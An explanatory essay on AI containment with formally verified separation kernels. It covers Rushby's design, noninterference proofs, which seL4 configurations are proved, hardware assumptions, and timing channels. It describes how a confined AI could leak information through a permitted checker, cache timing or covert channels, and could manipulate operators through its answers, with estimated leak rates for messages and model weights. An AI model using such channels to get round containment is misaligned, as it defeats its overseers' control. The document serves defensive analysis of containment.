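# Can Verified Separation Kernels Make AI Containment Provable?

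## The claim that containment can be proved, and its five premises

A separation kernel is small system software that divides a computer into partitions and lets them interact only along paths a designer has set in advance. Engineers use these kernels in aircraft, military systems and medical devices to keep a fault or an intruder in one program from reaching another. For a few of them, researchers have written computer-checked mathematical proofs that the kernel enforces this separation.

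Some people who work on AI safety would like to use proofs of this kind for containment, which means preventing an AI system from affecting anything outside its environment except in ways its operators permit. A proof covers every program that could run in that environment, including one far more intelligent than the people who built the environment, while testing covers only the attacks somebody thought to try. Critics worry mostly about what an AI could do through the outputs that people deliberately let out, rather than about the proofs themselves.

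### Kernels and proofs about them

The kernel is the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's privileged mode, with control over all memory and every device. Other programs run in user mode and rely on the kernel for what they need, so a fault in the kernel can affect any part of the system. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines, which implies thousands of bugs even on optimistic assumptions. A microkernel shrinks the privileged part by moving file systems, network code and device drivers into user mode. seL4, the microkernel Heiser works on, has about 10,000 to 12,000 lines.

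At that size, formal verification becomes possible. Verifiers write a specification, a precise statement of what the kernel must do, and then prove mathematically that the code does nothing the specification rules out. According to Heiser, the first correctness proof of seL4 took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof script for 8,500 lines of C. He adds that the effort grows with the square of the specification's size, which is a strong reason to keep kernels small.

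A theorem of this sort shows only that the code meets the specification. Researchers can also prove properties of the specification itself, for instance that a kernel obeying it does not leak secrets. But Heiser says bluntly that nobody can prove a specification has all the properties people expect of it, because those expectations are informal and a proof needs an exact statement.

A system's trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for its security claim to hold. *High-Assurance Separation Kernels* (Zhao, Sanán and colleagues, 2017) quotes an older definition that contrasts it with the much larger amount that "can misbehave without affecting security". Heiser describes verification as taking the kernel out of the trusted computing base, since a kernel that has been proved correct no longer has to be taken on trust. Under the definition above, the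 kernel stays in, and the proof is the reason for relying on it.

### Lampson's confinement problem

The goal of running a program without letting it leak data predates separation kernels. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer can run someone else's program on confidential data and prevent it from passing the data to the program's owner. He called this the confinement problem and approached it by listing ways a program could leak data.

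Some ways for a confined program to leak data are obvious. It can remember the data until its owner next calls it, write the data to a file the owner can read, or send the owner a message. It can also hide information in the bill, which the owner has to see. Other ways take more ingenuity. If the system forbids anyone to write to a file while someone else is reading it, the program can either open a file for reading or leave it closed. An accomplice outside then tries to open the same file for writing and learns one bit from whether the attempt succeeds. By using two more files as clocks, the pair can send a steady stream of bits. The program can also vary how much it computes and how much it reads from disk, while the accomplice watches the whole machine speed up and slow down. This channel is noisy, but codes from information theory can make the message get through reliably however small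 the effect is, as long as it is not zero.

Lampson sorted these into storage channels (the files and locks), legitimate channels (the bill) and covert channels, by which he meant paths not intended to carry information, such as the load on the system. Later writers usually count storage channels as covert too.

Lampson's simplest remedy was total isolation, under which a confined program calls no other program. He judged this "quite impractical", since even reading a disk or taking turns on the processor involves the supervisor, his term for the operating system's core. He therefore relied on a supervisor that the customer trusts, whose designers must list every channel and block each one. He proposed that the customer determine what goes into the legitimate and covert channels and that the supervisor enforce the choice, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating unneeded disk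 traffic. Where that is too inefficient, the customer can accept a limit on how much information leaks. Lampson thought all this feasible, but he doubted that there was "any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in a system of even moderate complexity. Much of the later work on verified kernels is an attempt to show that at least some of the channels can be identified rigorously.

Lampson also raised a second danger in his note, that the program may not do what its seller promised. He saw no general technical solution short of certifying the program itself, but he could put the problem aside because a cheated customer has the bad output as evidence and can claim restitution. For an advanced AI, this second danger may well matter more than the first, because the bad output could itself be the harm and restitution would come too late. Roman Yampolskiy later restated Lampson's question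 for such systems as the "AI confinement problem".

### Rushby's separation kernel

Rushby (1981) introduced the separation kernel in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*. He was unhappy with the secure kernels of his day, which imposed one security policy on the whole machine and often stopped legitimate programs from doing their work. For example, a program that queues documents for the printer has to read everyone's files, so it runs at the highest secrecy level. The rules then forbid it to delete a less secret file after printing it. Designers declared such a program a "trusted process" and let it break the rules. Somebody then had to verify the trusted process as well, with no clear account of what to prove about it.

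Rushby suggested starting instead from a system in which each component runs on its own machine, connected to the others by a few wires. The system's security comes from this physical separation and from a small number of trusted components that control what passes along the wires. The separation kernel's only task is to reproduce this arrangement on a single processor so that no component can distinguish it from separate machines. The kernel does not enforce a policy on what the components exchange.

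Rushby's worked example is an encryption device that sits between a computer and a network. A "red" component handles the computer's readable data, and a "black" component connects to the network. Data goes from red to black through an encryption unit, but the two sides also have to exchange packet headers, which they do over an unencrypted bypass. Because the red software is too large to verify, Rushby put a small program called a censor on the bypass to check that what passes looks like legitimate protocol traffic. He wrote that a fairly simple censor can reduce the bandwidth for illicit messages "to an acceptable level". That level is not zero, and the kernel does not determine what level is acceptable.

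The proof method he proposed makes the division of labour exact. Let REDABS be the function that takes a state of the real machine to the state the red partition would see if it had a machine to itself, and let BLACKABS do the same for black. Suppose the machine performs an operation on red's behalf that moves it from state X to state Y, and let REDOP be the corresponding operation on red's imaginary private machine. Then the proof must establish that

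REDABS(Y) = REDOP(REDABS(X)) and BLACKABS(Y) = BLACKABS(X).

An operation run for red has the same observable effect on red as if red were running alone, and no observable effect on black. Four further conditions impose similar requirements on input and output devices and on which operation comes next. These conditions describe complete isolation, but real partitions need to communicate. Rushby therefore cut the permitted wires for the purposes of the proof, giving each partition its own private copy of any object it shared with another. If the partitions are then completely isolated, the wires he cut were the only channels between them. The theorem does not cover what travels over those wires once they are reconnected.

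People have since used the term "separation kernel" more broadly. Zhao and colleagues include seL4 among the twenty implementations they compare. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, by seL4's developers, distinguishes it from standard separation kernels because it is a general microkernel whose mechanisms can support many policies, and its strongest isolation theorem applies to a suitably configured system.

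Conversely, a product can be called a separation kernel and hold an official certificate without a full proof of its code. The best-known case is Green Hills Software's INTEGRITY-178B. Richards (2010), in *Modeling and Security Analysis of a Commercial Real-Time Operating System Kernel*, describes a mathematical analysis in which a machine checked only some of the proofs. He says that matching the C code to the model is typically done by hand, and that the layer that touches the hardware was analyzed informally. The evaluation was still serious, and included penetration tests by the US National Security Agency (NSA). According to the National Information Assurance Partnership's *Validation Report Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel* (2008), the kernel can close most covert channels and limit the rest to below any chosen bandwidth, with some loss of speed.

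But the same evaluation assumes that, if covert channels remain, every program on the machine is trustworthy enough to outweigh the risk that it will use them. That assumption is reasonable for an avionics supplier's code, but not for an AI that people want to contain because they do not trust it.

### The argument and its premises

The claim that a verified separation kernel can contain an AI is easier to assess as an explicit argument.

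1. Theorem: the kernel enforces the stated policy on every program it runs.
2. Hardware: the machine behaves as the proof's model says.
3. Coverage: the proof covers everything that could carry the AI's effects outward.
4. Policy: what may cross the boundary is what the operators meant to allow.
5. Harmlessness: what crosses cannot cause the harm to be prevented.

Therefore the AI cannot cause that harm.

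The argument is valid. Let E be the set of effects the AI has outside its partition, S the set that the stated policy permits, I the set that the operators meant to permit, and H the set of harmful effects. An "effect" must include whole sequences of messages, since ten innocent answers may add up to a harmful one. The theorem, hardware and coverage premises together give E ⊆ S, and the policy premise gives S ⊆ I. The harmlessness premise is that I and H have no members in common, so E and H have none in common either. Including I, rather than trying to show directly that nothing in S is harmful, separates two kinds of mistake. An effect in S but outside I is a slip that an engineer might find and fix, while an effect in both I and H is one the operators were wrong to want to allow.

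The theorem, hardware and coverage premises secure the box, and none of them is trivial. Rushby's example kernel ran on a machine from which its designers had permanently banned direct memory access, which lets devices write to memory without going through the processor. The seL4 proofs still assume that direct memory access is in order, according to the seL4 Foundation's *Verification* page. Heiser (2021) reports in the lecture slides *Verification and seL4* that the NSA concluded in 2010 that validating separation kernels on ordinary commercial hardware was infeasible because the hardware was too complex.

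Coverage must hold for the whole installation. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) call their version effect exclusivity, which requires that every outside effect available to the AI pass through the interface they have verified. If even one network connection bypasses that interface, the AI can escape even though the theorem remains true.

Isolation is valuable when it holds. In a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, Boeing engineers rebuilt the mission computer of an autonomous helicopter on seL4. Professional attackers, given full control of the partition that ran the camera software, could not break out of it. The worst they could do was send false data to the mission manager over the permitted channel. The mission manager checked what it received, so the safety of the flight depended on both the isolation and that check. Checking camera data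 is manageable, but it is much less clear what it would mean to check a page of advice from a system that knows more than its reader.

This is why a contained AI needs all five premises. An AI that uses a permitted channel to talk its operator into disaster is still contained under the definition, but nobody would build a box for that kind of containment. The policy premise can fail through ordinary error. The developers of seL4 note that a system the size of their drone software contains tens of thousands of kernel objects and access rights, and that a mistake in setting them up could breach security. Their tools generate much of this configuration, along with proofs that it matches the intended architecture, but those proofs don't show that the architecture was a good idea.

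Harmlessness is harder still, and it also has an old precedent. Rushby discusses the ACCAT Guard, which passed messages between a highly classified computer system and a less classified one. A human "Security Watch Officer" had to review every message bound for the less classified system and decide whether to release it. A proof about the underlying kernel could not improve the officer's judgment.

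Supporters of verified containment differ in how much they claim. Moon and Varshney make a strong claim about the software layer through which an AI agent acts. They say no forbidden action gets through it, however capable the AI, because "an agent that cannot issue an action cannot succeed at it." Their claim does not cover deception or manipulation, which they leave to other methods. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, and separately David Dalrymple and colleagues, have proposed extending proof to hardware and to an AI's effects on the world.

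*Verification / Security / Containment*, a set of workshop slides by Kumar (2019), is an early and careful statement of the weak version. Ramana Kumar helped create CakeML, a compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, so he had no reason to understate what verification can do. He listed two uses for a verified box, experiments on early forms of general AI and a fallback if other safeguards fail, and described containment as "not a complete solution to control". According to his slides, any proof leaves a gap between what people want and the formal specification, and another between the formal model and the real system.

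Kumar also built a small example in which the box holds an "oracle", an AI whose only permitted effect on the world is its answers to questions. He named two ways an answer can still do damage. It may break the computer systems that handle it, or it may trick or tempt the person who reads it. To remove the AI's motive for giving such answers, he used a scheme from Stuart Armstrong. With probability one half, the box erases the answer, checks it privately and rewards the AI if it is right. Otherwise the box prints the answer and gives no reward, so the AI is never rewarded for an answer that a human reads. Kumar's toy task was to factorise a product of two primes, and he carried the proof down to x86 machine code. In a separate demonstration, he and his colleagues extended this kind of proof to the processor itself. This still required trust in the circuit-synthesis tools, the external memory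 and the formal requirements.

The specification on Kumar's slide gives the reward whenever the two numbers in the answer multiply to the number in the question. As written, the answer "1 and n" gets the full reward for every n, unless the routine that reads the answer rejects it, and the slide does not spell out that routine. The mistake, if it is one, is harmless in a toy example. But an expert wrote the specification, it is only about ten lines long, and the proof that the machine code meets it would still succeed.

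## What a separation proof says

The theorem's premise holds only if the kernel enforces its policy on every program it runs. Proofs about separation kernels usually express this as noninterference, a property that Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982. One partition interferes with another if anything it does changes what the other observes. A noninterference proof shows that this never happens between partitions the policy keeps apart.

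Earlier definitions of security specified which programs could read or write which files. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, objected that such definitions describe a mechanism, and that a system can follow the rules and still leak information. One of his examples was the influential model of David Bell and Leonard La Padula, which restricts access to files and similar objects. The model does not count the permission tables as objects, so two of its operations can leak information. Noninterference avoids this problem because it concerns what a partition can observe, regardless of how the information reached it.

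### Deleting a partition from the history

Rushby's version of the definition treats the computer as a machine that moves from state to state as partitions perform actions. It uses these symbols:

- s₀ is the state in which the machine starts.
- α is a history, meaning any finite sequence of actions by any of the partitions.
- run(s₀, α) is the state the machine reaches after that history.
- a is one further action, and dom(a) is the partition that performs it.
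- output(s, a) is what that partition gets back when it performs a in state s.
- u ⇝ v means that the policy lets partition u affect partition v. Every partition may affect itself.
- purge(α, v) is what remains of α after deleting every action by a partition that may not affect v.

The machine is secure if, for every history α and every action a,

output(run(s₀, α), a) = output(run(s₀, purge(α, dom(a))), a).

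Rushby suggests thinking of the action a as an experiment that a partition performs to find out what has happened so far. Suppose an AI runs in partition A, network software runs in partition N, and the policy gives A no way to affect N. The AI writes a file, N checks its inbox, and the AI then makes ten thousand requests to the kernel. Purging this history for N leaves only the inbox check. Any action N takes next must give the same result as if the AI had done nothing.

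The formula compares two runs of the machine, one of which is usually hypothetical. Barthe (2026), in *Formalization of Security*, classes noninterference as a "hypersafety" property because a violation only shows up across a set of runs. A log of everything that happened on the machine may therefore contain no event identifiable as the leak.

### From whole histories to single steps

There are infinitely many histories, so nobody can check the formula one history at a time. In a follow-up paper, Goguen and Meseguer reduced it to "unwinding" conditions, which concern single steps. The verifier first decides which parts of the machine's state each partition can see. Write s ~u t when the states s and t look the same to partition u, and step(s, a) for the state that follows when a partition performs action a in state s. In Rushby's formulation there are three conditions:

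1. Output consistency: if s and t look the same to the partition performing a, then output(s, a) = output(t, a).
2. Step consistency: if s ~u t, then step(s, a) ~u step(t, a).
3. Local respect: if dom(a) may not affect u, then s ~u step(s, a).

To see why these are enough, imagine two copies of the machine, both starting in s₀. The first runs the full history and the second runs the history purged for u. If an action comes from a partition that is allowed to affect u, both copies perform it, and step consistency ensures that they still look alike to u. If it comes from any other partition, only the first copy performs it, and local respect ensures that u sees no change in that copy, so the two still look alike to u. At the end of the history, u performs its experiment and, by output consistency, gets the same result from both copies.

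A verifier therefore has to check each kind of action once, for all states, instead of every sequence of actions. Rushby also proved a converse, that if a machine satisfies the formula, some choice of views meets all three conditions. The method can therefore, in principle, verify any machine that satisfies the formula.

### Letting the AI speak through a checker

An AI that can't affect anything outside its partition is useless, so operators will want to let some of its output out. The obvious design routes that output through a checker in a separate partition, C. The policy is then intransitive, because it permits A ⇝ C and C ⇝ N but not A ⇝ N directly.

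The formula above cannot express this policy. Since A may not affect N, purge deletes all of A's actions, and N must then show no trace of them, even when the checker has forwarded a message. Adding A ⇝ N to the policy would let A bypass the checker. The policy needs a purge that deletes A's actions only when C has had no chance to pass them on. Haigh and Young worked out such a definition in the 1980s, and Rushby made it precise.

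To purge for N, Rushby's function, ipurge, starts with the set {N} and works backwards through the history. At each action, it adds the partition that performed the action to the set if the policy lets that partition affect any member of the set. It then keeps the action if its partition is in the set and deletes it otherwise. The security formula stays the same except that ipurge replaces purge.

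Suppose the AI sends a message, the checker acts, and N then reads its input. As the history is traced backwards, the set grows from {N} to {N, C} to {N, C, A}, so the AI's action stays in the history and may affect what N reads. If N reads its input before the checker acts, the set is still {N} when the trace reaches the AI's message. The message is then deleted, and N must read exactly what it would have read without it.

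Only one unwinding condition changes. "Weak" step consistency requires step(s, a) ~u step(t, a) only when s and t look the same both to u and to the partition performing a. So after the checker acts, what N sees may depend on anything the checker could see.

Researchers needed several attempts to get this right. Goguen and Meseguer's first proposal for intransitive policies was wrong, as they soon recognised. Haigh and Young published an unwinding theorem that Rushby thought was either false or true of very few systems. He also reported a subtle flaw in his own earlier method of cutting the permitted wires, although the part that establishes complete isolation needed only small repairs. Given this history, he had a computer check his new theorem.

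The computer check did not settle which definition to use. Twenty years later, van der Meyden (2012) was still comparing a range of definitions in *Architectural Refinement and Notions of Intransitive Noninterference*.

### How seL4's proofs fit together

The developers of seL4 proved a theorem of this kind in stages. They completed the first stage, the functional correctness proof, in 2009. It establishes a relation called refinement between the code and its specification. This relation lets later proofs work with the specification, which is much simpler than the code.

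Thomas Sewell and colleagues followed in 2011 with a proof of integrity. A program on seL4 can use a page of memory, or control another program, only if it holds a capability for it. A capability is an unforgeable token that combines a reference to an object with a set of rights. *seL4: from General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement* (Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, 2013) summarises Sewell's result as showing that the running program's capabilities authorise every change to the system's state. A companion theorem shows that, in suitable configurations, no program's authority ever increases.

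Murray and colleagues' 2013 paper adds a proof about information flow. They proved a variant of intransitive noninterference for seL4's specification and used the refinement proof to carry it down to 8,830 lines of C. This last step is not routine, because refinement does not preserve secrecy in general. Suppose a specification lets a call return either 0 or 1. Code that always returns a secret bit meets this specification but leaks the secret.

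In an earlier paper, *Noninterference for Operating System Kernels*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues dealt with this by ruling out open choices wherever a partition could see the result. They had to make parts of seL4's specification more concrete, but they still found that reasoning about the specification took about a tenth of the work of reasoning about the code.

The scheduler, which decides which program runs next, also needed special treatment. If it ran one program only when another was idle, the first program's turns could reveal information about the second. Murray and colleagues model the scheduler as a partition that may affect all the others, since each partition can detect when it is running. No other partition may affect the scheduler, because the scheduler would then pass that influence on to every partition. To make seL4 fit this model, its developers added a fixed rotation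 between partitions.

With a fixed rotation, deleting a partition's actions from the history makes less sense, because the timing of that partition's turns is already public. *Above and Beyond seL4 Noninterference and Binary Verification PT 1* (2013), slides by NICTA's seL4 team, calls the property the team proved "intransitive nonleakage". The property concerns two starting states that agree on the scheduler and on every partition that could legitimately affect N during a given sequence of events. If the machine goes through that sequence from each state, what N can observe must be the same at the end.

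Nonleakage compares runs that start with different contents in a partition's memory, whereas the original definition compares runs with and without the partition's actions. For containment, nonleakage must cover the AI's choices as well as its data. It can, because the AI's program is also stored in the partition's memory, provided that the proof's model of the system derives the program's next action from that memory instead of fixing it in advance. Murray and colleagues claim this generality in their 2013 threat model, which lets the attacker run any instructions and attempt any kernel call.

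The final link is from the C code to the machine code. A compiler may contain bugs or interpret ambiguous C differently from the proof. For some processors, a separate tool proves that the compiled kernel behaves as the correctness proof assumes the C code does, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Trustworthy Systems, the research group that created seL4, says the tool does this automatically at moderate levels of compiler optimisation.

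The 2013 theorem applies only to a system set up in a particular way. It begins after an initial program has created the partitions, handed out the capabilities and destroyed itself. The proof revealed no leak that required changing the kernel's code, but it identified several ordinary features that partitions must not use with each other. For example, they must not send synchronous messages, because the sender waits until the receiver is ready, and the receiver can signal back by choosing when to accept. Partitions also cannot receive device interrupts, so device drivers have to keep checking their devices instead.

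The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* adds that confidentiality holds between the scheduler's domains, but not between arbitrary threads. If an operator runs an AI and its logging software in the same domain, no theorem covers the flow of information between them.

### Which configurations have which proofs

"seL4 is verified" can mean quite different things on different machines. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists the proofs for each processor and board, but it is out of date for 64-bit Arm (AArch64). The 2026 announcement *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* reports that Proofcraft, a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 verification work, has finished the confidentiality proof there. The Foundation's list also omits the machine-code proof for 64-bit RISC-V, so that entry in the table comes from Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*. The table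 shows the status of the proofs in October 2026.

| Configuration | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality | Machine code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm (ARMv7) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | Yes | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| 64-bit Arm (AArch64) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, according to Trustworthy Systems |
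| 64-bit RISC-V, mixed-criticality | Yes | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| x86-64 | Yes | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

Hypervisor mode lets the kernel host whole guest operating systems, and the mixed-criticality version adds strict limits on processor time. Small differences in set-up also affect which proofs are available. The "yes" entries for 32-bit Arm describe one board with floating-point support turned off, while another board with it turned on has only a proof of functional correctness. The proofs also assume a single processor core, as Heiser points out. On x86-64, the architecture of most servers, there is a proof that the kernel meets its specification but no listed proof that meeting it keeps partitions apart.

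Where the proofs do apply, the record is good. The seL4 Foundation says that no functional correctness defect has appeared in verified code since 2009. The Foundation promotes the kernel, so it is not a neutral source, but the code is open and an outsider could refute the claim by finding one such defect. The Foundation also reports small defects in every class of code the proofs don't cover.

One such defect shows how a partition can leak while the theorem remains valid. Programs take turns using a processor's single physical set of registers, so the kernel must save and restore the registers' contents whenever it switches programs. In a talk abstract about Proofcraft's work, Barry (2026) says that virtual-processor and floating-point registers required new proof techniques on AArch64.

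*seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (seL4 Foundation, July 2026) announced a fix for an Arm register that the kernel had not been switching properly. With the right timing, one guest operating system could overwrite a value that another was about to read. The flaw also affected verified configurations, because the proofs assume this switching code is correct. The next major release resulted from an audit of this kind of code, and in *seL4 News* the seL4 Foundation thanks the AI company Anthropic for reporting several of the problems.

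So the theorem premise is true of some real kernels on some real processors, as long as their assumptions hold. The defects found so far are evidence against the hardware and coverage premises instead.

### Which way the theorem must point

seL4's documentation describes confidentiality from the point of view of a program with secrets, which other programs must not learn. Containing an AI calls for the same theorem pointing the other way. The AI's partition is now the one whose actions must not be visible outside, as if everything the AI does were the secret.

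The direction of this guarantee is easy to get backwards. In an example from Murray and colleagues' 2013 paper, Partition 2 can read a page of Partition 1's memory and Partition 1 can send notifications to Partition 2, so information can flow only from Partition 1 to Partition 2. If the AI is in Partition 1 and confidential files are in Partition 2, the theorem guarantees that the AI never learns their contents, but the AI can still send Partition 2 anything. If the AI and the files swap places, the AI can read whatever Partition 1 puts on the shared page but cannot reply.

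An operator who wants to contain an AI needs the information-flow theorem as well as the integrity theorem. The integrity theorem limits what the AI can change, but it doesn't stop the AI from passing a message. In the shared-page example, Partition 1 writes only to its own memory, which it is allowed to do, so integrity holds even though Partition 2 reads the message from the shared page.

Containment also differs from ordinary secrecy because the owner of a secret normally wants to keep it, while a contained AI may be trying to get a message out, perhaps to another program that is looking for one. Murray and colleagues allow for this by assuming that all code outside the kernel is malicious and works together to break the policy. That assumption covers both Lampson's confined program and its accomplice.

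The best argument for verified containment is that the definition applies "for every history" and doesn't refer to how a program chose its actions. The theorem therefore covers any sequence of actions, whether it comes from a pocket calculator or an AI that can outthink its designers. Intelligence could help a program find a sequence that breaks the policy only if one existed, and the theorem rules that out. Learning more about the kernel would not help either, because Murray and colleagues already assume that the attacker knows the kernel's code and the configuration of the whole system.

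However, the guarantee covers only the actions and observations in the mathematical model. The model of seL4 includes what programs store but leaves out fine-grained hardware timing, so a program could still try to get information out through timing.

### A checker that lets 6.7 bits through

To see what the theorem means for the permitted path, suppose the AI sends 8-bit messages, each a number from 0 to 255. The checker forwards any number below 100 and drops the rest.

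To model this, let register m hold the AI's latest message and register x hold what N can read. The AI's action puts a number in m. The checker's action sets x to m if m is below 100, and to "nothing" otherwise. N's action reads x. The AI and the checker can read m, while N can read only x.

The three unwinding conditions for an intransitive policy all hold:

- Output consistency: N's reading depends only on x, which N can see. The other actions return nothing.
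- Local respect: the AI's action changes m and leaves x alone, so N sees no difference. The checker's action changes only x, which the AI cannot see, and N's action changes nothing.
- Weak step consistency: after the checker acts, the new x depends only on m, which the checker can see. After the AI acts, m is simply the number it sent.

So the theorem holds, and the AI can affect N only through the checker. The proof would fail if there were any way around the checker. For example, local respect would fail if the AI could write to x directly, and output consistency would fail if N could read m directly.

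For each message, N can receive any of the 100 numbers from 0 to 99, or nothing, which also carries information if N can detect that a message was due. With 101 possible outcomes, each message can carry up to log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits. An unchecked 8-bit message could carry at most 8 bits, so the checker removes only about a sixth of the capacity. At a thousand messages a second, the AI could send N roughly 6,700 bits every second.

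Suppose instead that the checker forwards every number, so its action always sets x to m. The new x still depends only on m, so weak step consistency still holds, and the other two conditions do not involve the checker's rule. The theorem remains true, and N receives all 8 bits. The proof would also work if the checker scrambled the numbers or forwarded only those above 200.

Rushby acknowledges this in a footnote to his own example, where data passes through an encryption unit and a bypass, calling it "a separate problem to specify what those components must do." A second proof could show that the checker drops every number from 100 upwards. That would establish the limit of 6.7 bits per message but would not restrict how the AI uses them. A hundred numbers are enough to encode the alphabet in upper and lower case, the ten digits and 38 punctuation marks and spaces, so the AI could still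 write to N in plain English.

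## Where the proof depends on the hardware

The hardware premise is that the real machine behaves as it does in the proof's model. A proof about the kernel cannot establish this, because it applies to the model of the processor and not to the processor itself. The seL4 developers acknowledge this and publish a list of their assumptions.

### What seL4's developers assume

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* includes these assumptions:

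- Hardware: the machine works as the formal model predicts, nobody has tampered with it, and it runs within its operating conditions.
- Assembly code: about 340 handwritten lines on Arm, which mainly deal with entering and leaving the kernel, are correct.
- Hardware management: the kernel handles the processor's caches and its store of recent address translations correctly, and doing so doesn't change how the kernel behaves.
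- Boot code: about 1,200 lines bring the kernel into the right initial state.
- Direct memory access: devices either never read or write memory on their own, or never misbehave when they do.
- Information channels: the model of the hardware includes every channel through which information could flow.

Careful engineering can largely meet most of these assumptions. The developers review the assembly and boot code by hand, and they once proved an earlier version of the boot code correct against a precise specification. But hand review is weaker than proof, and the kernel's failure to switch the Arm register properly was a fault in this kind of code.

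Direct memory access is harder to handle. Network cards, disks and the accelerators that run large AI models normally use it, and a device that can write anywhere in memory can overwrite the kernel. According to NICTA's 2013 slides, the information-flow proof applies only when direct memory access is disabled. Anyone who wants to use such a device and keep the guarantee has to verify its driver too.

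Unusually, the developers say outright that the assumption about information channels is false. The proof is still valid, but it rules out leaks only through the channels in the model. It needs this assumption for confidentiality, but not for functional correctness or integrity.

### A theorem without a clock

The confidentiality proof covers storage channels, in which one program leaves information somewhere and another later reads it. *Time Protection* (Ge, Chothia and colleagues, 2018) specifies that the proof rules out such channels through any part of the machine's state that the kernel touches. The proof does not cover timing channels, which convey information through how long something takes.

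Noninterference compares the outputs of two runs of the machine, not their timing. Suppose the network partition reads a number and gets 7 in both runs, but waits longer for it in one. The outputs are equal, so the theorem treats the runs as identical, although a program with a clock could tell them apart. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) explains that the seL4 verification has no concept of time and therefore supports no claims about timing.

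Adding time to the model is difficult. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) points out that chip makers deliberately leave the relevant details out of the instruction-set architecture, the published description of what a processor's instructions do. This lets them redesign a chip without breaking existing programs. Buckley and colleagues think a complete description would be far too complex for a proof, even if one existed.

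Much of this undescribed hardware exists to make programs run faster. A cache, for example, is a small, fast memory that keeps copies of recently used data. It never changes the result of a program, only the speed. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, illustrates how it can leak information between two programs that take turns on one processor. Suppose the AI runs in partition A and a network program runs in partition N:

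1. N reads some of its own data, and the processor puts a copy in the cache. If N read the data again now, it would get it quickly.
2. The kernel switches to A. The AI uses some memory of its own.
3. If that memory competes for the same part of the cache, the processor discards N's copy to make room.
4. The kernel switches back to N, which reads its data again. The read is slow if the AI's memory use displaced the copy, and fast if it did not.

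N now has some information about what the AI did, even though N received correct data each time and the AI wrote nothing that N could read.

Ge and colleagues measured a leak of this type on an Intel processor running seL4. They had divided the cache so that the two partitions' own data could not compete for space, but the sender could still signal because its kernel calls changed which parts of the kernel were cached. The channel carried 0.79 bits every 2 milliseconds, or 395 bits per second, and a more efficient encoding would have carried more.

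An AI can send information out of the machine this way only if another program passes the signal on, and there may be no such program. But a guarantee that holds only if no other program relays the signal is much weaker than the one the theorem seems to offer.

### Time protection

Ge and colleagues proposed that operating systems should provide time protection, just as they already provide memory protection. Time protection aims to stop partitions from sharing any hardware state that affects speed. Where possible, the kernel gives each partition its own part of the hardware. Otherwise, it clears the hardware's state before the next partition runs.

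The kernel can divide large caches by choosing which memory each partition gets. A page's address determines which part of the cache, called a colour, can hold it. A cache of size S has S/(wP) colours, where P is the page size and w is the number of places in the cache where any one piece of data can go. With the usual 4 KiB pages, the Intel machine's 256 KiB second-level cache, where w is 8, has 256/(8 × 4) = 8 colours. If the AI gets four and everything else gets the other four, neither side can displace the other's data. The first-level data cache holds only 32 KiB, also with w = 8, so it has a single colour and the kernel cannot divide it.

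The kernel has to flush, or clear, the first-level caches and other small stores in the processor core whenever it switches partitions. Flushing creates a timing channel of its own, because it takes longer when the cache holds more modified data. To hide this variation, the kernel makes every switch last a fixed worst-case time. Each partition also gets its own copy of the kernel, and the kernel blocks interrupts from one partition's devices during another's turn.

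These measures cut the leak through the kernel from 0.79 bits per round to 0.0006. Most benchmark programs slowed by less than 2% when the kernel divided the cache. Another leak, through the second-level cache, fell by a smaller factor, from 2.7 bits per signal to about 0.05. Ge and colleagues attributed the remainder to the prefetcher, a circuit that predicts which data a program will need next. Turning it off reduced the leak to 0.0064 bits.

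According to Buckley and colleagues, mainstream x86 and Arm processors gave the kernel no way to reset all of this hidden state. Chip designers can provide one. Nils Wistoff and colleagues added an instruction called fence.t to an open-source RISC-V processor core. It clears all the core's hidden state and always takes at least a set time. The instruction closed every known timing channel on the core and took up only 0.4% more silicon.

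### How far the proof has come

With suitable hardware, a proof about timing becomes conceivable. Buckley and colleagues' method tracks every memory address that the kernel might touch while working for a partition, and requires all of them to belong to that partition. Reads and writes to those addresses can't affect another partition's part of the cache, so the proof allows for any sequence of them, at any speed, without predicting how long anything takes. At each switch, flushing removes what is left in the core and padding hides how long the work took.

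If the hardware behaves as the proof assumes, the resulting theorem extends a kernel's confidentiality to the caches and the clock, as long as the kernel is secure in the older sense, accesses only the right addresses and switches partitions correctly. Buckley and colleagues did not prove that seL4 meets these conditions. In July 2026, Sison reported that the proof for seL4's abstract specification was still in progress, as was the work to extend it to the C code.

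Even when finished, this proof will cover only a restricted machine. It assumes complete isolation between partitions and a single processor core that runs one program at a time.

Permitted channels are difficult to add, even if they run only one way. Suppose an operator lets the AI read, but not write to, a page of reference data that N supplies. Reading the page can change what is in the cache, and N may detect a difference in speed the next time it uses that page. The AI could therefore send a signal by choosing whether to read. Sison describes this problem for one-way channels in general. The software remedies his group evaluated are slow, waste space or still leak, so the group has turned to a RISC-V cache that can flush selected parts on command.

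### What a slow leak can carry

Without a complete proof, an operator can reduce a timing channel and measure how much it still leaks. Whether that leak matters depends on what the AI might send.

At a leak rate of 1 bit per second, a 2,000-byte message (16,000 bits, or roughly a page of text) takes about 4.4 hours to leak. A terabyte of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, is 8 trillion bits and takes about 250,000 years. The table adds the two rates from Ge and colleagues' experiment with the kernel, where 0.0006 bits every 2 milliseconds equals 0.3 bits per second.

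| Leak rate | 2,000-byte message | One terabyte of weights |
|---|---|---|
| 395 bits per second (without full time protection) | 41 seconds | 640 years |
| 1 bit per second | 4.4 hours | 250,000 years |
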